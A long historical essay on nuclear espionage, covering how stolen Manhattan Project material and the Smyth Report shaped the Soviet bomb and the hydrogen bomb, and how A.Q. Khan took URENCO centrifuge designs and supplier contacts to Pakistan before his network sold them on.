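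Kurchatov had few people to act on the stolen material. Shamberg counts 74 employees at his Moscow laboratory in April 1944, of whom 25 were scientists. Miners in the Pamir Mountains were sending down uranium ore on donkeys and sometimes camels. In a letter of 29 September 1944, he told Beria that the effort abroad was on a scale never seen in the history of science and that the Soviet situation was "completely unsatisfactory". By then Moscow had received thousands of pages from the Manhattan Project. Holloway thinks espionage would have helped the project more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

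Beria took over the project from Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, at the end of 1944, and it began to move faster. Even so, he and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more staff in May 1945.

Spies had been telling Moscow about the bomb for four years, but Stalin committed the country's resources to the project only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he signed a decree that set up a Special Committee under Beria with power to give orders to any ministry. Kurchatov's handwritten notes of a meeting in January 1946 record Stalin's instruction to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

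### Checking the stolen material

In September 1945 the Special Committee created Bureau No. 2 to translate and process foreign documents. Pavel Sudoplatov, a secret police general, headed it, and one of his deputies had organised the murder of Leon Trotsky.

In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin said that only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read what the bureau produced, and that they had to sign a promise not to spread it. Kurchatov kept documents in his desk and passed on their contents without saying where they came from. His colleagues admired his scientific intuition, or supposed that another group was working on the same problem. Most of them believed they had built the bomb without help and thought stories about spies were American propaganda. Many were shocked to learn otherwise in the late 1980s.

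The material was also hard to use. Gordin describes it as patchy, often out of date and written in English by people Soviet officials did not trust. He thinks only about 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 pages the spies delivered were very pertinent. He also says none of it gave the scale of anything. That can't be right about the bomb, since Fuchs's June 1945 report included measurements, but it may be closer to the truth about the factories.

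Beria set up parallel laboratories to check the data two or three times. He kept a group of German scientists working on the bomb in near-complete isolation from the Soviet teams, in case those teams failed. He also distrusted the physicists. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria watched the instruments and asked, "Is that it?" When a physicist showed him some plutonium on another visit and invited him to feel that it was warm, Beria replied that someone could have heated it.

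Moscow's best check on the intelligence about the weapon itself was to compare two sources. Fuchs and Theodore Hall had both reported that plutonium was unsuitable for a gun-type bomb and that the Americans were using implosion instead. This was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium samples to measure and so could not yet have discovered the problem themselves. The warning let them plan for an implosion bomb before they had made any significant amount of plutonium.

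Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, decided to copy the American bomb, which was the safest choice because the design had already worked in New Mexico. Khariton told Holloway that they were under pressure to be quick. They may also have been afraid. A story circulated that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and afterwards used it to award medals, giving the highest honours to those who would have received the heaviest sentences. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but the story shows what the scientists thought was at stake for them.

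### What the Smyth Report gave away

Soviet engineers also learned a great deal from the published Smyth Report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to Gordin, General Groves's staff applied a rule that the report should contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out in one or two years. This was an odd standard for a secret meant to last five or ten years, because a year or two saved on each of several problems could add up to a large part of the American lead.

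According to Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet readers used the report as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers the project drafted. They also learned from it how large the American effort had been. Groves thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical ones, which he had kept back. His critics thought an outline of the whole programme would save a rival more time. Gordin believes the critics were "more right than wrong".

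The spies supplied the implosion method and much of the practical detail that the Smyth Report left out. Each source made up for the other's main weakness. Beria could not let thousands of people read the stolen papers, but he could print the Smyth Report in Russian and give it to all of them. The few people who had read the stolen papers could recognise what the report omitted. Groves, who released the report, did not know how much the spies had taken, so he could not judge what it would add.

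### How a stolen design weakened the ore monopoly

Groves had also tried to control the raw material. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust under Groves's control cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough uranium for a bomb.

American and Soviet teams searched Germany for uranium as the war ended. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory due to become part of the Soviet zone, and American bombers hit a plant north of Berlin that had made uranium metal. A Soviet team that included Khariton found another 100 tons of oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run Germany's uranium metal production, went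 to the Soviet Union and helped set up a plant there.

In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains in the Soviet zone of Germany, and Eastern Europe became the early project's main source of ore. Miners also worked new deposits in Central Asia. Many were prisoners, and very few were ever released, as a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books notes.

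The monopoly was bound to end, because uranium is fairly common. Before 1939 its main use was as a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it and people thought it was rare. But the shortage of uranium, which Gordin calls the bottleneck, slowed the Soviet project more than any gap in its knowledge of physics.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the leak of the implosion design undermined this control on material. According to the essay, enriching enough uranium from the Soviet Union's poor ore for a gun-type bomb would have been slow and costly. The same ore was good enough for making plutonium, and Fuchs and Hall had supplied the implosion design that a plutonium bomb needed.

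I think the stolen implosion design helped the Soviet project mainly by letting it build a plutonium bomb without waiting for its enrichment plants. Soviet engineers had serious trouble with those plants and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks that if they had had it earlier, their first bomb would have been the simpler gun type. With the implosion design, they could put their scarce uranium into a reactor instead. It's not obvious that this saved any ore, because Ord's figures for the American programme imply that the plutonium route used more natural uranium for each bomb.

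### The test of August 1949

Kurchatov originally aimed for a bomb in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date, and the schedule slipped again after problems forced the engineers to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year.

The Soviets exploded the only bomb they had on 29 August 1949 on the steppe of Kazakhstan, where they had built bridges and tunnels and tethered animals at various distances to measure the effects. Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had attended the American tests of 1946 as a Soviet observer, watched the explosion. After four years of checking, Beria still wanted confirmation from someone who had seen an American bomb, so he drove over shortly afterward to ask Meshcheryakov whether it had looked the same.

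The Soviet government did not announce the test. American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it over the North Pacific, and President Truman made the test public on 23 September. The United States had set up its detection system only just in time. Without it, the United States might not have known that its monopoly had ended.

### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. That would make the containment time six or seven years instead of four. He based his estimate on the strength of Soviet science. The country had good physicists, radiochemists and engineers, and before the invasion Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had worked out many of the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the estimate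 seems to be an informed guess rather than the result of a model, but leans toward accepting something close to it.

The enrichment plants provide a rough check on Holloway's date. They delivered highly enriched uranium in 1951, which would have allowed a gun-type bomb at about that time, without implosion. The check is imperfect because spies had also passed on information about enrichment, and without it the plants might have delivered the uranium later.

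A more common estimate is that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Max Perutz, a molecular biologist who had been interned with Fuchs in 1940, traced the figure in the London Review of Books in 1987. Russian physicists had told Rudolf Peierls, Fuchs's former employer, that the saving was one to two years, and the former head of an East German nuclear institute had put it at two. These sources were closer to the project than any Western historian, but most Soviet physicists still did not know in 1987 that it had used stolen material. Peierls's informants were therefore also guessing, unless they belonged to the small group with access.

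Perutz distrusted all such numbers. Research does not proceed at a steady rate, and a single mistake can delay it for years. German physicists never achieved a chain reaction during the war, partly because they had measured one important quantity wrongly. The Soviet project might have made a similar mistake and taken much longer than Holloway supposes.

Gordin suggests in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that espionage may have saved no time at all. Soviet scientists had to translate the material, repeat the experiments and adapt the results, which might have taken about as long as doing the research from scratch. He accepts that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". In his Carnegie Council talk, he made the weaker claim that the Soviet Union would probably have made a bomb "in not much longer" without the spies.

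*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right to me, and the physicists would have had to do much of the checking anyway. A better argument that the stolen design saved little time is that the date of the test depended heavily on when there was enough plutonium. If Khariton's team would have finished their own implosion design before the plutonium was ready, the stolen one did not bring the test forward. But they might well not have finished in time, because they would have discovered plutonium's tendency to react early only after making some.

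The wartime intelligence about reactors and plutonium was also of limited value. It reached Kurchatov in 1943, but he had only a small laboratory in which to use it, and the Smyth Report would have told him much of it in August 1945. I would guess that the spies saved the Soviet project between one and three years, with a small chance that they saved many more. Nobody can measure the time saved, because it depends on how well the Soviet physicists would have done without the stolen material.

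### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also gave Moscow information about the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. This information was much less useful, and the evidence about it is better.

The physicist Edward Teller had worked on such a weapon at Los Alamos, and Fuchs attended a conference there in April 1946 that reviewed Teller's design, the "classical Super". Fuchs passed an account of the design to the Soviet Union in 1948. Beria's officials responded by setting up two groups. They gave Fuchs's material to Zeldovich's group but not to Igor Tamm's, which included Andrei Sakharov.

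This was close to an experiment on the value of espionage, and the group without the stolen material did better. Sakharov thought of a different design, the "layer cake", which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953. Soviet scientists did not give up on Teller's design until early 1954. The Americans had also found that it would not work, but only after Fuchs had stopped spying, so he could not tell Moscow.

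American scientists argued about the damage at the time. Hans Bethe, Fuchs's former chief at Los Alamos, wrote in May 1952 that every important point of the early American programme had been wrong, so a Soviet project based on it must have failed in the same way. Teller was less sure and feared that Fuchs had revealed radiation implosion, which became central to the successful design he and Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951.

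Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports the findings of German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who used an archive closed to foreign scholars. The findings mostly support Bethe, since Fuchs's information did not lead to a workable weapon. But Teller was right that Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation implosion, which Fuchs had denied to the FBI. Soviet physicists did not see why the idea was important, and neither did Teller until 1951. The Soviet physicists still knew about it, though, and it's hard to rule out that it helped them later.

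Soviet scientists arrived at their own version of the Teller-Ulam design in early 1954 and tested it in November 1955. Shortly before the test, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. Holloway reads this as evidence that the Soviet scientists had found the idea themselves. The Americans had first tested the principle in November 1952, so independent discovery ended their monopoly on it in three years.

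Intelligence affected the pace of the Soviet work. Goncharov found that reports from the United States had aroused Soviet interest in a hydrogen bomb. But public news from the United States may have affected the pace as much as Fuchs did. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the fission bomb and took no action. Truman announced an American hydrogen bomb programme on 31 January 1950, and by the end of February Stalin had signed decrees for a Soviet one.

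### How far American forecasts missed

Most Americans who made a forecast expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. Gordin has collected many of their predictions:

| Forecaster | When | Prediction for a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | Probably 15 to 20 years, if the work was secret |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
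| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, and possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The CIA did no better only weeks before the test, estimating on 1 July 1949 that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1951. A few people expected a bomb too early. The chemist Irving Langmuir told Congress in the autumn of 1945 that it might take the Soviet Union two and a half years, an error about as large as Bethe and Seitz's.

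Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of the time the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Groves knew that he controlled almost all the known uranium, but he could not tell anyone, so he justified his estimate by disparaging Soviet industry and science. He was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles, but he underestimated how far Stalin could go to overcome them by taking factories from Eastern Europe, using prison labour and letting civilians go without. Groves also knew more than the other forecasters about Soviet spying, but as far as Gordin can tell, he did not factor it into his estimate.

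People who gave the popular answer of "five years" agreed less than it seemed. Some meant five years until the first test, and others meant five years until a stockpile. Many who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1948, so the predicted date kept moving later and only a Soviet test could prove them wrong.

Historians disagree about why American intelligence did so badly. In *The Nuclear Spies*, Vince Houghton blames the break-up of the centralised wartime system. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues doubt this in *Book Review Roundtable*, because the Americans became sure about the German project only when they could enter German laboratories and question the scientists, which was impossible in the Soviet Union. Two of them also blame the exclusion of outside scientists after the war. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues and thought highly of them, while many officials assumed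 that the Soviet Union was backward.

### Stalin and the Korean War

A year or two matters most if something important happened in that time, and the event usually suggested is the Korean War. In 1948 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin refused, fearing that the United States would intervene, but agreed in 1950. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, following the historians Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, argues that he changed his mind partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

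The dates are consistent with this, since North Korea attacked in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, and a delay of even one year would have put the test after the invasion. The essay adds that the spies could have made a difference even if Gordin is right that they saved no time. Without them, the Soviet Union would have faced a greater risk of a long delay, and Stalin would have been less sure when he would have a bomb.

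But North Korea had also gained a powerful friend on its border when the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949. Stalin had said in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves, and he knew that the test had used up his only one. Gordin thinks there is a lot of evidence that the test was a major motive for the attack, but considers the question unsettled while the North Korean archives are closed. If Stalin expected the bomb to keep the Americans out, he was wrong, because Truman sent forces within days.

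## How Khan took centrifuge designs from URENCO

The gas centrifuges that A.Q. Khan copied in the Netherlands in the 1970s descended from machines that captured German and Austrian specialists had worked on at the Black Sea coast. The specialists did this work while Soviet engineers were struggling with their first enrichment plants.

### From Sukhumi to Almelo

The Americans had tried centrifuges first. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia used one to separate chlorine isotopes in 1934, and later worked on uranium for the Manhattan Project. But Wood and colleagues explain that nobody had yet made bearings that could survive the speed, and the project chose gaseous diffusion instead.

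In the summer of 1946, the German scientist Manfred von Ardenne took Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, from a Soviet detention camp to an institute in Sukhumi. Zippe ran the experimental work on rotors there under the physicist Max Steenbeck, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and came up with a bearing that worked.

Soviet authorities released the group in the mid-1950s, and American intelligence officers intercepted Zippe in the summer of 1956. At a conference the next year he realised how advanced his Soviet team's designs were, and he patented the centrifuge. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission gave him a contract to repeat his Russian work in Virginia. The Soviet Union lost this secret without a theft, because it let Zippe go home knowing how to build the centrifuge.

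American officials now wanted to keep the centrifuge secret themselves. In a memo, *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, the commission's head of classification warned that the design could give an "unfriendly nation" a way to separate isotopes with little energy (Marshall, 1959). Union Carbide, a contractor, reported that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant for a few weapons, and could do it sooner with a more experienced country's help. The National Security Archive, an American research group that published the report, notes that Pakistan later did much the same.

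John McCone, the commission's chairman, knew secrecy might fail but thought it "worth trying", according to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*. In 1960 the British, West Germans and Dutch agreed to classify their centrifuge work too. Zippe had to choose between doing secret research in the United States and leaving the country. He did not want to work on weapons, so he went back to Germany and joined a forerunner of URENCO, as the Wilson Center's *The History of the Gas Centrifuge and Its Role in Nuclear Proliferation* recounts.

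West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 and set up URENCO the next year. They wanted fuel for their power stations without depending on the United States, which had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium. The Dutch partner, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), had its plant in Almelo. The treaty required all three countries to agree before anyone from another country could see the centrifuge designs.

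### Khan at FDO

Khan was born in Bhopal, British India, in 1936 and moved to Pakistan in 1952. He came to Europe in 1961 and studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972, with a new doctorate in metallurgy, he joined the Physical Dynamic Research Laboratory (FDO), an Amsterdam firm that did contract work for UCN. His thesis supervisor had recommended him. His job was to help make the centrifuge's metal parts stronger.

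The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs rated Khan's post as low sensitivity, so the BVD, the Dutch internal security service, did only a simple administrative check, which found nothing against him. The interior minister explained this to a parliamentary committee, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979). *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) adds that Khan got his clearance partly because he had a Dutch wife. She was in fact a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport.

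*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) dates Khan's first visit to the Almelo plant to 8 May 1972, within a week of his first day at work. Although he had no clearance for the plant, he went back many times with his employers' consent. Almelo's formal rules were very strict, but the staff did not take them very seriously.

*The Khan Affair*, a summary of a British government file, gives two accounts of how Khan gained access to secret papers. In one, his clearance covered only "restricted" material, and he saw secret documents because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he had clearance up to "secret", but a security officer failed to notify the three-country commission that had to approve foreigners, and lost his job over it. Afterwards URENCO blamed FDO, FDO blamed the Dutch security authorities, and the authorities blamed URENCO.

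Khan's best opportunity came in the autumn of 1974. UCN was rushing to set up a German centrifuge at Almelo and needed someone to translate the documents. Khan, who spoke German and Dutch, had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. They covered two German designs, the G-1 and the G-2, and the G-2 was the most sophisticated centrifuge of its time. He also spent several days in a part of the site called the "brain box", and someone noticed him carrying a writing pad in the production area.

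FDO also needed some of its manufacturing reports in English. Khan offered to have his wife translate them and took them home, according to a secret Dutch government report of July 1979 that the radio programme VPRO Argos obtained and described in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005). FDO's security inspector, who was also its head of personnel, drew up the list of what the couple had translated.

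There is no evidence that Pakistan planted Khan at FDO or that he took the job to spy. India's first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, was the likely turning point. That September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his services. Bhutto's government told him that it would need him but that he should stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more.

Khan had probably already volunteered to help Pakistan by the time UCN gave him the German designs. A more thorough check in 1972 might have found nothing, because he may not yet have intended to spy. Only a second check after the Indian test could have raised the question of whether he would, and the Dutch had no system for rechecking people. Pakistan was not yet an obvious suspect either. Judging by the British file, officials may not have recognised it as a proliferation risk even in the later 1970s.

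### The warnings

Sources disagree about when the Dutch became suspicious. Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began to watch Khan soon after he started work, because he had asked technical questions unrelated to his projects. But the interior minister told parliament in 1979 that Khan's unusual interest in the centrifuge became clear in 1975, and according to the British file, he worked without incident until then. His neighbours remembered seeing cars with diplomatic plates outside his house from the spring of 1974, before his letter to Bhutto, but they mentioned this only after an investigation had begun.

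The best-known warnings came from Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO. He had a high opinion of his own role and told the story many times, with variations. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK), compares his account with the surviving records. The ministry was not neutral, since the lawyers were deciding whether the state owed him compensation, but the report does set out which papers exist.

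| Veerman's account | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| In 1975 he twice rang FDO's parent company, anonymously, about a foreign colleague | The Dutch whistleblowers' authority accepted this in 2020. The ministry cites no record from 1975 and could not establish whether he named Khan |
| In September 1976 he told the parent company's directors and a BVD officer what he suspected | A memo of 20 September 1976 in the security service's file |
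| In 1977 Khan wrote to him from abroad and asked for photographs of secret material | He gave the BVD his letters from Khan in 1979 |
| The BVD and the police questioned him about 30 times | The file records three BVD interviews, and there is one police report |
| Officials interrogated him in prison for two or three days | A summons survives for a single day, 16 February 1983, as a witness |

At the meeting in September 1976, Veerman said that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. He had also been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. By the time of the meeting, Khan had been gone for nine months. Veerman later told the police that he had warned his superiors while Khan was still at FDO. This fits the anonymous calls, but the government's 1979 inquiry dated his first warning to the 1976 meeting.

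*How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), from the Dutch Socialist Party (SP), which took up Veerman's cause, says the police arrested him and took him to the Bijlmerbajes, an Amsterdam prison. He had been summoned to a hearing before an examining magistrate whose office was apparently in the same complex, which may be where the prison story comes from. Nobody has found a record of the hearing, so it is impossible to check his claim that those present put pressure on him.

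In October 1977, FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a shortage of work. He had shown the management Khan's letter a few months earlier. The whistleblowers' authority concluded in 2020 that his reports had probably led to the dismissal. According to the BVD's notes of a 1979 interview, Veerman said that a director had asked him several times for the letter and told him it would be better to burn it, but that he had refused.

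Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the case, doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan by listening to Veerman, as politicians have often claimed. He thinks better intelligence work might have stopped Khan. The dates partly support van Delft, because Khan had already translated the German documents before Veerman's first call. A search of Khan's house in 1975 might still have found copies before they left the country, but an anonymous call that may not have named him would hardly have justified a search.

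### What the authorities did

In October 1975 someone reported that Khan had asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. A security officer at the Ministry of Economic Affairs then had FDO move him off centrifuge work. A second BVD inquiry did not establish that he had obtained vital information. On 15 December he went to Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and later resigned by letter, effective March 1976.

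In a January 2006 debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, defended the decision not to arrest Khan. The law required firm evidence of a crime, he said, and prosecutors had none until it emerged in 1979 that Pakistan was enriching uranium. This is a fair account of the criminal law, but the Dutch could still have told their partners about a suspicion. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years to inform London, according to Hansard (1980), the British parliamentary record. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, replied that a Dutch report, which she could not discuss, had examined how far officials understood the importance of what Khan had done.

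Ruud Lubbers gave a different explanation in 2005. As economics minister in 1975, he had been responsible for guarding the centrifuge project, and he later became prime minister. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports his claim that the Dutch held back from acting against Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA asked them to, so that it could learn more about his activities. The New York Times had reported two such requests in 2004, but it dated them to the late 1970s and the 1980s, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. Khan no longer lived in the Netherlands by the late 1970s, so a request then could only have concerned his return visits.

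No document has confirmed Lubbers's account. Donner told parliament that he knew of no source for it, and the US State Department declined to discuss events "long in the past", as Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* records. Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was recalling events from 30 years earlier, and his account shifted the blame to Washington for a failure at his own ministry. His claim about 1975 is possible, but a simpler explanation, based on the documented inquiry of that year, is that the Dutch let Khan go because the BVD had not found enough to hold him.

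### The investigation and the trial

After the affair became public in 1979, the Dutch government appointed a group of civil servants to investigate it. The parliamentary committee on intelligence objected to officials investigating other officials' mistakes and would have preferred independent outsiders. The government sent parliament an adapted version of the findings in February 1980. It released the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) only after 26 years, with names removed.

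The public version of the Dutch report on Khan was milder than the secret one. VPRO Argos quotes the secret version's conclusion, from July 1979, that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuges, including the 4M, then the most modern Dutch design. An appendix lists translation work he did on the 4M from 1975. The report to parliament did not mention the 4M, according to *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a page on Kernenergie in Nederland, a website about the Dutch nuclear industry. For the next 25 years the government maintained that he had taken only outdated technology.

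Prosecutors opened a case against Khan in 1981, and an Amsterdam court convicted him of espionage in his absence on 14 November 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1985 an appeal court overturned the verdict because the prosecution had sent the summons to an address where he was not living. The appeal did not address the substance of the case, and he was never retried. In June 1986 prosecutors decided not to prosecute him again because the events were too long ago. Donner later added that Pakistan would not have extradited him and that a new summons might have failed in the same way.

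After declaring Khan unwelcome, the Netherlands let him in at least three times on humanitarian grounds, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. In December 1988, Dutch police detained and expelled him. The government could have served him a summons then if it had wanted to.

The others involved were not punished much either. Courts acquitted FDO and another Dutch company, Van Doorne's Transmissie, in 1984. Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's who became one of his main suppliers, got a 12-month sentence in 1985 for illegal exports. The court's file on Khan has since disappeared, though the verdict and a record of the court session survive. Government archivists concluded in 2005 that someone had probably destroyed the file under the normal rules, but could not rule out that a borrower had failed to return it.

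### The designs and the supplier list

Nobody has an inventory of what Khan carried to Pakistan. Laufer writes that Khan left with copied blueprints. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Dutch economics minister, told parliament in 2006 that Khan had "probably" not taken any. Khan denied at the time that he had passed on the documents he took home.

The centrifuges themselves are better evidence. The Dutch inquiry concluded that Pakistan had obtained and replicated an early UCN centrifuge. Western intelligence agencies later established that Pakistan had also built the two German models whose documents Khan had translated. In 2003 and 2004, inspectors found more signs of URENCO designs in centrifuges in Iran and Libya, two of Khan's later customers. Detailed design information clearly got out, perhaps because Khan photocopied drawings, kept his translations or filled that writing pad.

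Brinkhorst was more certain that Khan had taken contacts with URENCO's suppliers and knowledge about them. Pakistan lacked the industry to make centrifuge parts, so even a perfect set of drawings would have left it with years of work in metallurgy and precision machining. With Khan's list of suppliers, it could buy many of the parts instead. Thirty years later, the Dutch government removed the suppliers' names from the 1979 report before publishing it, because the names and the descriptions of components would together make a sort of shopping list, even for very old technology.

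Pakistan began to use this knowledge before Khan left his job. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Two Dutch companies then supplied 6,200 unfinished steel tubes for the rotors. (*The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, puts the number at 6,500.) Khan visited the factory himself. The Dutch authorities asked the companies not to deliver the tubes, but they had no export ban to invoke, and the order was too big for the companies to refuse.

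Secrecy rules covered the drawings but not the parts, most of which had other uses. Philips, for example, sold spare parts for cooling machines to a chemical company in Islamabad and assumed the company would use them itself. No one asked until much later whether the company was a front. Pakistan finally attracted attention in Britain when it tried to buy inverters with specifications that suited only enrichment centrifuges.

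### From Khan's return to weapons-grade uranium

Khan first worked for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, but he quarrelled with its leaders. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory and control of the enrichment programme. Khan also took charge of building a plant at Kahuta.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1975 | Pakistan starts to buy parts from URENCO's suppliers |
| 15 December 1975 | Khan leaves the Netherlands |
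| 31 July 1976 | He founds the Engineering Research Laboratories |
| 4 April 1978 | Pakistan enriches uranium for the first time |
| 1984 | The Kahuta plant becomes fully operational |
| Mid-1980s | Pakistan has enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon |
| May 1998 | Pakistan carries out its first nuclear tests |

Pakistan first enriched uranium less than two and a half years after Khan's departure. It took about six more years to go from a few working machines to a reliable plant. Breivik and Toft attribute the delay to technical problems whose solutions Pakistan could not buy. Politicians wanted quick results, so the engineers put speed ahead of precision, and the centrifuges broke down and had to be replaced. Much of what the engineers lacked was probably the tacit knowledge that Khan could not copy at Almelo.

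Pakistan also had help from China, whose technicians worked at Kahuta in the early 1980s. In a 1983 report, the American government said it suspected that China was assisting with both the fissile material and the bomb design. Nobody outside the two governments knows how much difference this help made, so the stolen designs cannot fully explain the plant's success.

Khan supplied the fuel for Pakistan's bomb. The country's Atomic Energy Commission, his rival, designed the weapon, although Pakistanis often call Khan its father.

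The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979, when it learned about the Kahuta enrichment plant. It resumed aid in 1981 because it needed an ally after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the plant reached full operation while Pakistan was receiving that aid.

### Thefts after 1975

Khan kept asking for URENCO's secrets after he returned to Pakistan. Besides the letter to Veerman, the British file describes approaches to other URENCO staff and contractors, some through intermediaries. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a list of files the Dutch government has released, includes several of his letters to former colleagues.

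The evidence that anyone gave him what he wanted is suggestive but weaker. A later Pakistani centrifuge, the P-4, resembled a URENCO model called the TC-10 in some respects, including its output. URENCO developed the TC-10 between 1979 and 1983, so Khan could not have seen the design while he was at FDO. Arms Control Wonk's *When Did Pakistan Stop Theiving?*, a blog post about the journalist Mark Hibbs's reporting, concludes that a confirmed link would strongly suggest further thefts. But Khan's engineers had years of experience by then and had started from the same family of machines, so they might have developed a similar design on their own.

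The case of Iraq is much clearer. The leak came from a contractor, as it had at FDO. At least two experts at MAN, a German company that worked with URENCO, gave Iraq blueprints for the G-1 and a nearly complete set for a far more advanced machine. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found German blueprints in Iraq with the owner's markings still on them.

Information may have leaked from FDO before Khan arrived. In 1987 it emerged that two Czechoslovak trainees could have had access to all of its secret centrifuge research from 1968.

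The Dutch tightened security in their programme in the late 1970s, but Nuclear Engineering International notes that the lessons did not spread to Germany. After the discoveries in Iraq, URENCO investigated fully and found no evidence that any of its own staff had passed technology to outsiders. It then severely restricted what consultants and contractors could see, about 20 years after one of them had sent Khan to Almelo.

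## How the Khan network sold the designs on

In the mid-1980s Khan began to order about twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan's enrichment programme needed, apparently to stock up for customers abroad. Breivik and Toft report that Western intelligence services could not understand the extra orders because they thought he was buying only for Pakistan.

Pakistan was also replacing its first production centrifuge, the P-1, with the P-2, a faster machine adapted from the German G-2. This left Khan with surplus P-1s. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) write in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that he and his associates wanted to make a profit and find more work for their foreign partners. Khan also believed in Muslim solidarity and resented Western controls on nuclear technology.

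### Friends, middlemen and Dubai

The exporters were largely the same people who had supplied Pakistan. Heinz Mebus, a German engineer who allegedly took part in early talks with Iran, was a friend from Khan's student days in Berlin. Henk Slebos had known Khan since Delft. The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner had allegedly dealt with him since the 1980s.

Khan's chief organiser was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had taken over his family's company in 1985 and met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Khan treated Tahir like a son and paid for his wedding, the only occasion when most of the network's members were in one place. According to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir later told police in Malaysia, his wife's country, that the network was loose, with no rigid hierarchy and no head. This account suited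 Tahir because it made him one middleman among many.

A typical workshop imported metal and equipment, made one kind of part and sent it to Dubai with false papers about who would use it. Front companies there repackaged the goods and shipped them to the customer. Dubai's free trade zone had few meaningful controls, and most of the equipment that inspectors later found in Libya had passed through it, some of it more than once.

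Most Western countries still did not control the export of many basic centrifuge parts. The network also took advantage of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls. Members checked sales to one another less strictly, so companies in Turkey and South Africa, both members, could easily import what they needed. Malaysia was not a member, and its own controls were weak.

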